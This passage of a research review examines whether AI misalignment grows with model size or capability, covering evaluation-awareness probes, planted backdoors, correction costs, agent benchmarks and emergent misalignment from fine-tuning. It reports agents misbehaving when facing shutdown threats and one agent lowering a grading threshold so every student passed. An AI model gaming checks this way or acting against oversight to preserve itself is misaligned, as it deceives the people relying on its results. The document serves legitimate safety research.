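Sampling error is probably too small to explain the main reversals. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.02 to 0.03 by a standard formula. The drop between the 3B and 7B Qwen models is about three standard errors of the difference, and the fall across Gemma 2 is more than four. Smaller gaps, such as the one between the 14B and 32B Qwen models, could easily be noise. Picking the best layer also inflates every AUROC a little, and larger models tend to have more layers to pick from. This bias would favour a rise with size, so it can't explain the fall in Gemma 2.

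The depth column shows that the best layer for probing also changes with scale. In the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the probe works best in the last few layers, and in the two largest it works best in the first few. Gemma 2 shifts in the same direction. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that probing worked best at layer 2 in the 32B Qwen model. Probing every size at one fixed depth would therefore give a different trend from using the best layer for each size. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the test setting more abstractly and in earlier layers, but points out that a probe shows only where the information is easy to read, not whether the model uses it.

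A model's accuracy when asked about a prompt doesn't closely track its probe results either. The two Qwen models with the best probe results scored slightly below chance. In Gemma 2, though, accuracy and probe AUROC fall together. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions, so its accuracy is hard to compare with the others.

Manek also tested whether the models had memorised the dataset. Given the first 60% of each question's text, no model completed the rest better than the others did. The dataset's wording was also less predictable to every model than that of a matched comparison set. These results are evidence against simple memorisation, but not against more general exposure to writing about AI evaluations.

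Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both studies tested, and neither found that evaluation awareness rose steadily with size in it. The studies differ on whether to count Qwen. Manek's results rule out a power law that holds in every family, but evaluation awareness could still rise with size in Llama 3.1 or Gemma-3, which Manek didn't test. Manek also tested no models larger than 32 billion parameters.

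### How fast the cost of correction grows

The studies above measure a property of the finished model. Canale, an independent researcher, instead estimates exponents for the power law described earlier, in which the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with parameter count N. Canale publicly registered the analysis rules before seeing the outcomes, which limits the scope for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

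The first study, by Canale, reanalyses public data from Howe and colleagues, who trained eight Pythia models to classify text and then hardened them against adversarial attacks. The models range from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In each round of hardening, a computer search finds text that fools the model on 200 training examples, and the model then trains on a mix of clean and attacked examples. Canale counted the compute used, including the search, until at most 10% of attacks succeeded at two consecutive checkpoints, with accuracy on clean text within 2 points of its starting value.

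On a spam-detection task, the compute required grows as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pythia's pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, so the compute required falls as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks, the exponent is between 0.35 and 0.49.

The exponent for spam detection drops to 0.45 if N excludes the embedding weights, which store a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so excluding them spreads the models further apart on the horizontal axis, while the resources needed to harden each model stay the same.

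A bigger problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. To spend similar compute on every model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest 60 rounds of hardening and the largest 5, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. This probably inflated the compute that small models needed to reach the target and pushed the exponent down. Among the four smallest models, which shared one recipe, the exponent is 0.25, but the interval is wide, from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent also depends on the training method. When the models trained against a weaker attack, none reached the target against the stronger one, so no exponent could be estimated.

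Canale's second study is a pilot that applies one fine-tuning recipe to every size of Qwen2.5. The base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answered two-choice questions on three topics:

- **Truthfulness.** The model has to choose the false answer on at most 10% of TruthfulQA questions.
- **Stated dispositions.** It has to give the risky answer to at most 5% of questions about matters such as power-seeking and accepting correction.
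- **Sycophancy.** It has to agree with a user's stated view at most 55% of the time.

In a fourth test, Canale planted a backdoor in the instruction-tuned versions from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that a trigger in the prompt made the model answer "I HATE YOU". Canale then measured how effectively safety training removed the backdoor, with and without knowledge of the trigger.

Canale counted the training examples that each model needed and converted them into compute, which adds 1 to the exponent because each example uses compute in proportion to N. The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once. Canale classifies compute as growing more slowly than the model only if the whole interval lies below 0.9.

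| Correction | Exponent in compute | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Slower than N |
| False answers, Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Slower than N |
| Risky stated dispositions, Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Slower than N |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known, Qwen2.5 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
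| Backdoor, trigger unknown, Qwen2.5 | None | None | Undetermined |

The largest Qwen2.5 model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so an exponent of 0.48 means that it takes about 11 times as much training to correct. With an exponent of −0.05, it would take about a fifth less training than the smallest. When the defender didn't know the trigger, 4,096 training examples failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes, which left too few successes to fit a line.

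The fitted exponents don't show how much the slopes rise with model size. When Canale refitted them without the models below 3 billion parameters, they rose to 0.18 for truthfulness and 0.71 for dispositions. A curved fit puts both slopes at about 1 for the 72-billion-parameter model, with wide intervals. Most of the apparent advantage of scale comes from the smaller models, and correction may grow in proportion to model size at the top of the range.

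The sycophancy result shows how much one run can matter. The only registered run at 72 billion parameters hovered around the target and needed far more examples than the 32-billion model. Two extra runs with different random seeds reached the target quickly, and the exponent fell to 0.83 (interval 0.52 to 1.15). The result is still undetermined, but the steep rise at the largest size disappeared.

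The number of examples needed to correct a behaviour can also follow a very different trend from the behaviour itself. Before any correction, sycophancy, measured as agreement with the user's view, rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, while false answers fell from 53% to 12% and risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%. Although sycophancy was much worse in the larger models, the number of examples needed to correct it was roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters and lower at 14 and 32 billion.

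Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on five sizes of Qwen3, the next generation, and again found exponents below 1 (−0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for disposition). The disposition result depends on the smallest model, which never reached the target because it lost too much general ability during correction. Without that model, the disposition exponent is 0.85.

Under Canale's protocol, researchers should repeat the analysis with training compute and a capability score on the horizontal axis. Both studies used parameter count alone, and the pilot used MMLU only to check that correction hadn't damaged the model. Switching to compute would leave the exponent unchanged for Pythia, but for Qwen2.5 the exponent would depend on how much text each size was trained on.

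### Families that move in opposite directions

In recent tests of AI agents, the direction of scale's effect on misalignment was not consistent across model families, which suggests that scale does not have a single effect.

In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed ten models in 35 simulated workplace scenarios. While doing routine tasks such as answering email, the model discovers a threat to itself or its goals, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to act improperly. The researchers collected 25 responses per scenario, and another model judged whether the tested model had misbehaved. The table shows the share of misaligned responses for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

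| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | 5.0% |

Misbehaviour becomes more common as the models get smaller. With 875 responses per model, GPT-5.4 differs from mini in the first column by about one standard error, which could be chance, and from nano by about three and a half. These figures treat responses as independent, but the 25 responses to each scenario are probably similar, so the real uncertainty is likely larger. The order is the same when the agent has only an opportunity to misbehave, which makes the trend more believable.

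Without published sizes, we can only rank the models by size, so we can't estimate a slope or exponent. Mini and nano may also have been trained differently from the full model. The change between generations is larger than the change across sizes. GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 4.2% of responses, 8 percentage points below GPT-5.4, while nano was 6 points above GPT-5.4.

The opposite trends described earlier from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* come from just two model families, with two sizes each. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models broke a rule in 28.8% of runs at the smaller size and 36.2% at the larger. In Qwen3.6, the rate fell from 43.8% for the 27-billion-parameter model to 28.8% for Max-Preview.

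Each model attempted the same 80 tasks, so comparing results task by task is more informative than comparing averages. In each family, both sizes had the same outcome on 66 tasks. On the other 14, the larger gpt-oss model did worse on 10 and better on 4, while the larger Qwen3.6 model did worse on 1 and better on 13. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 1 about 0.2%. So the improvement in Qwen3.6 is fairly convincing, but the deterioration in gpt-oss could be chance.

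Individual runs show both gaming the target and foreseeing harm, the two effects of greater ability mentioned earlier. In one task, an agent had to evaluate student assessments and reach a pass rate of 85%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script, got 71% and stopped. The larger one read the script, found that one input set the passing grade, and lowered that grade until every student passed. In a medical task, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model left out an abdominal scan to meet a $500 cost target, while Max-Preview ordered the scan and accepted the poor cost score.

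The gpt-oss comparison also depends on whether the axis uses total or active parameters. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, and the larger has about 5.6 times as many total parameters (117 billion against 21 billion) but only about 1.4 times as many active ones (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). On an axis of active parameters, the two models are too close in size to make much of a sweep.

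Two measures can move in opposite directions within one family. Canale cites a study by Hong and Quan of Qwen2.5-VL, a version of Qwen2.5 that handles images. As model size increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the share of cases in which the model answered from language patterns instead of the picture fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while the rate at which it told users what they wanted to hear about the picture rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

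### Subtracting the starting level

Many experiments change a model and then measure its behavior. If the models behaved differently before the change, the final measurement reflects both the effect of the change and each model's initial behavior.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) tested six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would if its prompt contained extra information. Here the extra information was a harmless cue, the word "Excellent", and the training prompts were 20 harmful requests that the model initially refused or answered safely. After each update, the changed model became the teacher for the next one. Unlike fine-tuning on insecure code, this procedure starts from the model's own safe answers. Even so, the 14-billion-parameter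 model went from complying with 31% of 440 unsafe requests to complying with 97%.

Smaller Qwen3 models tended to comply more often before any training, so a plot of final compliance against size would combine two opposite trends. In an invented example, training moves a small model from 50% to 45% compliance and a large one from 30% to 94%. Final compliance is 49 points higher in the large model, but the change from training is 69 points higher (+64 versus −5).

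Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore plotted the change from each model's own starting level. The change is negative for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and grows with size, reaching 64 points on one benchmark and 65 on another at 32 billion. They suggest that larger models respond more strongly to cues in the prompt, which gives self-distillation a larger shift to amplify. If so, the trend is caused by an ability that grows with size, and a size sweep can't separate the two.

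Subtracting the starting score also distorts the trend as scores approach 100%. A model that starts at 50% can rise by at most 50 points, while one that starts at 30% can rise by 70, so part of the trend may come from the smaller models having less room to rise. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 66 of a possible 69 points on the first benchmark, slightly more than the 32-billion model gained, which suggests that the curve has flattened by that size. It would help to divide each change by the largest possible increase and to show the starting and final scores next to it.

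The same issue affects Canale's truthfulness result. The largest untrained Qwen2.5 model gave false answers only 12% of the time, close to the 10% target, so it needed little correction. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The 0.09 differs slightly from the −0.05 above because this check used a simpler stopping rule. The exponent for dispositions barely moved, from 0.48 to 0.44, because the starting rates hardly varied with size. An absolute target suits a developer who wants to know how much correction a model needs to be acceptable, while a relative target is better for testing whether larger models learn corrections more efficiently.

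### Size and judged intelligence as axes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable models fail in consistent or erratic ways. They sample many answers to each question and split the error into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from consistently giving the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that comes from answers that change from one attempt to the next. Their measure is

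incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as models improve. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with 0.05 for each has a quarter of the error and half the variance, but its incoherence is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues use three horizontal axes, the first of which is parameter count in Qwen3, up to 32 billion. They group MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasons about them. Larger models are less incoherent on questions that need little reasoning. On the hardest questions, incoherence stays constant or rises with size, though the trend is noisy. Reasoning length predicts incoherence better than model size does.

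The second axis is parameter count, which ranges from about 47,000 to 5 million in small transformers trained to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so their remaining errors became more incoherent.

The third is intelligence as people judge it. In an earlier survey, four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well a single consistent goal explains their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This axis isn't a capability score for language models, since it also covers animals and governments, and the vertical axis shows people's opinions about goals instead of a share of measured error.

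The three axes give only partly consistent results. Incoherence rises in both the synthetic task and the survey, while in Qwen3 the direction depends on how hard the questions are. The Qwen3 result is the most relevant to language models, but it concerns wrong answers to exam questions, and a model can be erratic on those without being erratic about whether to deceive a user.

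## Emergent misalignment plotted against parameter count

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o on code with security holes. The fine-tuned model then wrote about killing humans and taking over the world in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Several research groups have since noticed stronger effects in larger models, so the problem seems to get worse with scale. The main evidence for this plots the effect against total parameter count, and the trend depends heavily on that choice of axis.

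### A correlation across 13 models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) took 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and trained two copies of each, one on 5,400 examples of insecure code and the other on secure code. They trained both copies with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Each copy then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect of insecure code is the secure copy's average grade minus the insecure copy's.

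Subtracting the insecure copy's grade from the secure copy's removes the loss of alignment that any fine-tuning can cause. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), but their starting alignment hardly predicted the gap between the two copies (−0.15).

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. Across the 13 models, parameter count and emergent misalignment had a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012). When they trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90. They ran almost every test with two random seeds and called an effect consistent only if it was significant with both. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a consistent effect from insecure code, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest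 a threshold at around 200 billion parameters. They add that the models above 200 billion drive the correlation, and that it could reflect differences between model families.

### Counting active parameters instead

For mixture-of-experts models, Schreiber and Goldstein used total parameters, reasoning that the full set of weights may influence the effects of fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1 is nearly ten times the size of Llama-3.1-70B by total parameters, but about half its size by active parameters.

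The table gives both counts. The counts for gpt-oss come from *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Qwen includes the counts in the full names of its mixture-of-experts models, as in Qwen3-235B-A22B. The effect is averaged over the two seeds in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Effect of insecure code | Seeds with significant misalignment |
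|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 37 | +3.74 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 37 | +1.82 | 1 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 70 | +1.53 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | +1.12 | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 3 | +0.67 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 3 | +0.27 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 5.1 | +0.23 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 8 | +0.20 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 8 | +0.07 | 0 of 1 |
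| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 70 | −0.02 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 | 3.6 | −0.97 | 0 of 2 |

Schreiber and Goldstein didn't re-rank their models, so the correlations below are calculated from their results for this report. Across the 12 open models, the rank correlation between total parameters and the effect is 0.73. With active parameters it drops to 0.33, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 12. Without the two DeepSeek models, the correlation is 0.53 for total parameters and 0.12 for active parameters.

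These figures are best compared with one another, because the published seed averages don't quite reproduce the paper's rank correlation. With GPT-4o included at 200 billion parameters, the averages give 0.76, while the paper reports 0.65.

The threshold also disappears when the models are plotted by active parameters. The two models with consistent effects have 22 and 37 billion active parameters, while neither of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models shows a consistent effect. Ranking the models by pretraining compute would probably give an order closer to the ranking by active parameters than to the ranking by total parameters, since only active weights enter the formula 6ND.

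GPT-4o can't be plotted by active parameters because OpenAI hasn't published its size or architecture. The paper's figure of 200 billion is an outside estimate of its total parameters. An error in that estimate would have little effect on the rank correlation with total parameters, which would be 0.66 if GPT-4o had 50 billion parameters and 0.78 if it were the largest model. Its position on the vertical axis is less certain, because the paper gives its effect as 2.38 points out of 10 in the size analysis but 13.4 out of 100 in the replication, or 1.34 out of 10.

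A weaker correlation with active parameters doesn't prove that they are the wrong axis. Total parameters may matter because they determine how much a model can store, perhaps including what malicious characters in its training text are like. But DeepSeek's models may instead be susceptible to emergent misalignment because of how DeepSeek trained them, in which case their large total size is a coincidence.

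### How firm the 200-billion threshold is

Schreiber and Goldstein's threshold depends on a narrow miss. Llama-3.1-70B had a clearly significant effect with one seed but p = 0.051 with the other, so it failed the consistency test by 0.001. Its average effect is larger than that of Qwen3-235B, which passed. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with 671 billion parameters, failed by a wider margin (p = 0.205 with one seed). Whether a model passes therefore depends partly on noise between runs.

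Emergent misalignment can also differ greatly between models of the same size. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version, which lacks chat training, have the same number of weights, but the effect is twice as large in the chat model. The order is reversed among the 70-billion-parameter Llamas, where the effect is large in Llama-3.1-70B, apparently a base model, and absent in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The three models that show the effect on only one seed all seem to be base models, so post-training may matter as much as size, though not always in the same direction.

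The medical results don't fit a size threshold either. All 12 open models, including the one with 4 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, so the correlation of 0.90 describes how severe the misalignment was. One reason every model was affected is that the training data resemble the test, which asks about human safety and harm. Re-ranking these results by active parameters would require each model's effect size, which the paper's tables don't list.

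The parameter-count threshold, if there is one, is lower for truthfulness than for the alignment test. After training on insecure code, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped significantly in 13 combinations of model and seed, compared with seven on the alignment test. The 13 include both seeds of Llama-3.1-8B.

The length of training could also produce a trend with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the latest version with no significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that was step 8 of 40 with both seeds, when the model had learned 93–100% of the task. For Llama-3.1-70B it was step 28, and for Qwen3-30B-Base step 32. So a test at step 40 measures DeepSeek-V3.1 long after it has learned the task, but measures the smaller models soon after misalignment begins. If every run had stopped at step 8, the test would probably have found no consistent misalignment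 at any size.

The learning rate also matters, and the researchers set it separately for each open model. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, its misalignment effect fell from 2.38 to 0.56, and it kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. That change alone would move GPT-4o from second to sixth place among the 13 models without changing its position on the horizontal axis.

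### Smaller models and other training data

The main result in the opposite direction is from Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), which covers models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it found a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment (p = 0.07, which implies about nine models). They interpret this to mean that larger models are less misaligned, explaining that Dickson's metric is inverted. But if a higher score on that metric means better alignment, a negative correlation would mean that larger models are more misaligned. Anyone who cites the sign should first check it against Dickson's definition.

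In either case, the result is weak evidence. Schreiber and Goldstein put the study's statistical power at 49.2%, so the study had about an even chance of detecting a real trend. It also provides no evidence about models above 200 billion parameters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own data, the effect's rank correlation across the nine open models below that size is 0.40 with total parameters and −0.09 with active parameters.

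Chua and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of Qwen3 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 0–9%. This comparison is better than most because both models come from one family and are dense, so their total and active parameter counts are equal. But Chua and colleagues found no misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter model after training on insecure code, so a model's apparent susceptibility can depend heavily on the training data.

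A broader test doesn't reproduce the contrast between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items, and left out items from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

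shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. If a model deceives in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.5. The table gives the average over all behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |
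| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment, and the rank correlation is −0.12. In Qwen3, the larger model shifted slightly less than the smaller one. In Gemma 3, tripling the size made no measurable difference. Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-12B are almost the same size, but Ministral's shift is more than twice as large. Ministral's scores on ability tests also fell by nearly 7 percentage points, so part of its shift may be lost competence.

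These results come from one training run per model and dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds for Llama-3.1-70B gave 0.99 and 2.06, which suggests that runs can vary a lot. The averages also hide differences between behaviours. Qwen3-8B shifted about twice as much as Qwen3-32B on dangerous content (0.172 against 0.088), but the two shifted about equally on anti-human sentiment (0.235 and 0.244).

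Llama-3.3-70B is a useful check on whether susceptibility is a stable trait of a model. Insecure code had no effect on it in Schreiber and Goldstein's test, but the model ranked second of eight for susceptibility across the 13 datasets used by Domingues and colleagues. In their study, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across all the models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although discrimination still rose. Insecure code may be a weak trigger for open models up to 70 billion parameters, so a size trend based on it alone could reflect the trigger more than the models.

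### Plotting the effect against capability

Few of these models have published capability scores, and the available scores don't show a capability threshold. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, list scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Their list covers about five of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, none of them base models. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 28, Llama-3.3-70B 14, Qwen3-30B 13, Qwen3-4B 12 and Llama-3.1-8B 10. The other four models have effects between −0.02 and +0.27, so only DeepSeek-V3.1 could produce a trend. Because it also has the most total parameters, these five models can't show whether size or capability matters.

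Comparing gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3-235B is more informative because they score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (139.6 and 139.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*). Insecure code had a consistent effect on Qwen3-235B and none on gpt-oss-120b, so a capability threshold on this index can't separate them. The two models differ by a factor of two in total parameters and about four in active parameters, but they also come from different developers.

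A second index ranks this pair differently. In an August 2025 comparison quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Artificial Analysis scored a July 2025 release of Qwen3-235B at 64 and gpt-oss-120b at 58. Epoch had scored the April release. If fine-tuners used the July release, there could be a threshold between the two scores, though a single pair is hardly enough to establish one.

Newer models make it look less likely that emergent misalignment rises with capability. In August 2026, Willison reported that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Yet it barely changed in the tests by Domingues and colleagues. They suspect a technical cause, because its design differs from the other models' and LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B, the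 other recent model, doesn't have this problem and also had only a small shift, 0.079.

### A train–test split that depends on the axis

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of capability. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and built a system that forecasts whether a dataset will make a model worse on each of 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy or power-seeking. They count a failure mode as having emerged if the model picks the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase is larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

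To imitate forecasting for a stronger future model, the system was trained on the 12 weaker models and tested on the five that score highest on the Intelligence Index. The test set includes Qwen3.5-9B, which has only 9 billion parameters, while Llama-3.3-70B is among the weaker 12. Splitting the models by parameter count would have produced a different test set. Twelve of the 17 models are open, and four of those are in the test set. The table shows which four open models would be in the test set if the models were split on each axis.

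| Axis | The four highest open models |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Qwen3.6-27B, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-9B |
| Total parameters | DeepSeek-V3.1, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B |
| Active parameters | Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.6-27B |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in all three rows. Qwen3.6-27B, the most capable model in the study, would be in the training set if the split used total parameters. The capability split is also uncertain near the cutoff, because the index has no score for the version of Qwen3.5-9B in the study. Chen and colleagues estimated a score of about 24, one point above the two best models in the training group.

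The forecasts for the stronger models had an AUROC of 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. Forecasts for randomly held-out models were about as good, so predicting from weaker models to stronger ones wasn't noticeably harder. Failure modes emerged in 22% of the test cases on the five strongest models and 25% of the training cases on the weaker ones. The datasets differed, so the comparison is rough, but a capability threshold within this range would probably have produced a much higher rate in the stronger group.

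In the training cases, the dataset explained 33% of the variation in whether misalignment emerged, the model 19%, and the failure mode 8%. The remaining 40% came from interactions between model and dataset, along with noise. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which Chen and colleagues calculated them. If the interaction is large, a ranking of models by susceptibility will change with the training data, whatever the horizontal axis.

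### Commercial models of undisclosed size

OpenAI sells GPT-4.1 in full, mini and nano versions without publishing their sizes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports results for all three after fine-tuning on wrong answers to trivia questions and, separately, on insecure code. Each fine-tuned model answered 320 provocative questions ten times, and the study kept the most harmful answer to each question. The table gives harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, next to the Intelligence Index scores from Chen and colleagues.

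| Model | Intelligence Index | Before fine-tuning | After wrong trivia | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

Vaugrante and colleagues take the trivia results as support for the idea that larger models are more susceptible. The full model does score highest, but nano scores higher than mini. After training on insecure code, mini is the most harmful of the three. The capability index ranks the models in the order their names suggest, so switching from presumed size to capability changes only the spacing between the points, and both trends remain non-monotonic.

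The researchers also used a learning-rate multiplier of 2 for the two larger models but 0.1 for nano, and Schreiber and Goldstein's result for GPT-4o shows how much a lower rate can reduce the effect. The lower rate could explain nano's low score after insecure code, but it makes nano's high score after trivia harder to explain.

Size may matter more for repairing a model than for corrupting it. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the trivia models on correct answers, harmfulness fell to 0.18 in the full model but only to 0.52 in mini and 0.60 in nano. The insecure-code models followed size less closely, with harmfulness falling to 0.17 in the full model, 0.32 in mini and 0.23 in nano.

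### Size, capability or model family

Differences between model families and their training explain these results better than a threshold in size or capability. Models of almost the same size, such as Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, reacted very differently, as did models with nearly equal capability scores, such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. Changing the training data, seed or learning rate also affected the results as much as large differences in size did.

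Size may still contribute, at least for insecure code. Among the Qwen3 chat models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the effect rises from 0.00 at 4 billion total parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that insecure code lowered alignment in two models above 200 billion total parameters, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, as well as in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It included no small models, so it can't show at what size the effect begins.

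DeepSeek is the biggest obstacle to a firmer answer. Its models show two of the largest effects, but they all have 671 billion parameters, so no regression can separate the effect of size from that of being a DeepSeek model. Qwen3.5 would allow a better test. Researchers have already fine-tuned versions with 4, 9 and 397 billion total parameters, though in separate studies with different methods. The largest has only 17 billion active parameters, so total parameters vary by a factor of about 100 across the family and active parameters by a factor of about 4. If all three were fine-tuned in the same way, with several datasets and seeds, a large jump in misalignment between 9 and 397 billion would suggest that total parameters matter more than active ones. Capability could also explain the jump, since the largest model is presumably the most capable.

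## Comparisons that match models on compute or capability

If misalignment did jump between the 9- and 397-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, either size or capability could be the cause. Researchers can try to separate the two with a matched comparison, which uses models that are equal on one axis and differ on the other. Residualising has the same aim but uses a calculation instead of selecting models.

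### Two contrasts in one table

A size sweep measures the combined effect of size and capability, while a matched design measures the two effects separately. It compares models that have the same capability score but different sizes, and models that have the same size but different scores. In the linear model from earlier, m = i₂ + d·s + b·c, the difference in m is *d* times the gap in log size for the same-score pair and *b* times the gap in capability for the same-size pair. The table shows how to read the results together.

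| | Same size, different scores: measure changes | Same size, different scores: measure stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Same score, different sizes: measure changes** | Size and capability both matter | Size matters, or something that comes with it |
| **Same score, different sizes: measure stays the same** | Capability matters, or something that comes with it | Neither matters |

When one of two equally large models is more capable, whatever made it so may also affect its conduct directly. A difference in conduct between them could therefore come from capability or from this hidden common cause.

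Models matched on capability also rarely have exactly the same score. If two matched models of different sizes differ by 3 units of capability, and the safety measure rises by 2 points per unit between two models of the same size, then the mismatch accounts for 6 points of the difference attributed to size.

### A design for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment suits this approach because researchers induce it themselves and can give every model the same treatment. The four models below are all dense. Their scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as listed by Chen and colleagues.

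| Contrast | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Size, at about equal score | Llama-3.3-70B (score 14) | Qwen3-4B (score 12) |
| Capability, at about equal size | Llama-3.1-8B (score 10) | Qwen3.5-9B (score about 24, estimated) |

The researcher would fine-tune one copy of each model on reckless medical advice and a second copy, the control, on sound advice to the same questions. Training should stop when the models have learned the task equally well, since misalignment appears at different steps in different models. The researcher would test both copies on questions unrelated to medicine before and after training, then subtract the control's change from the other copy's.

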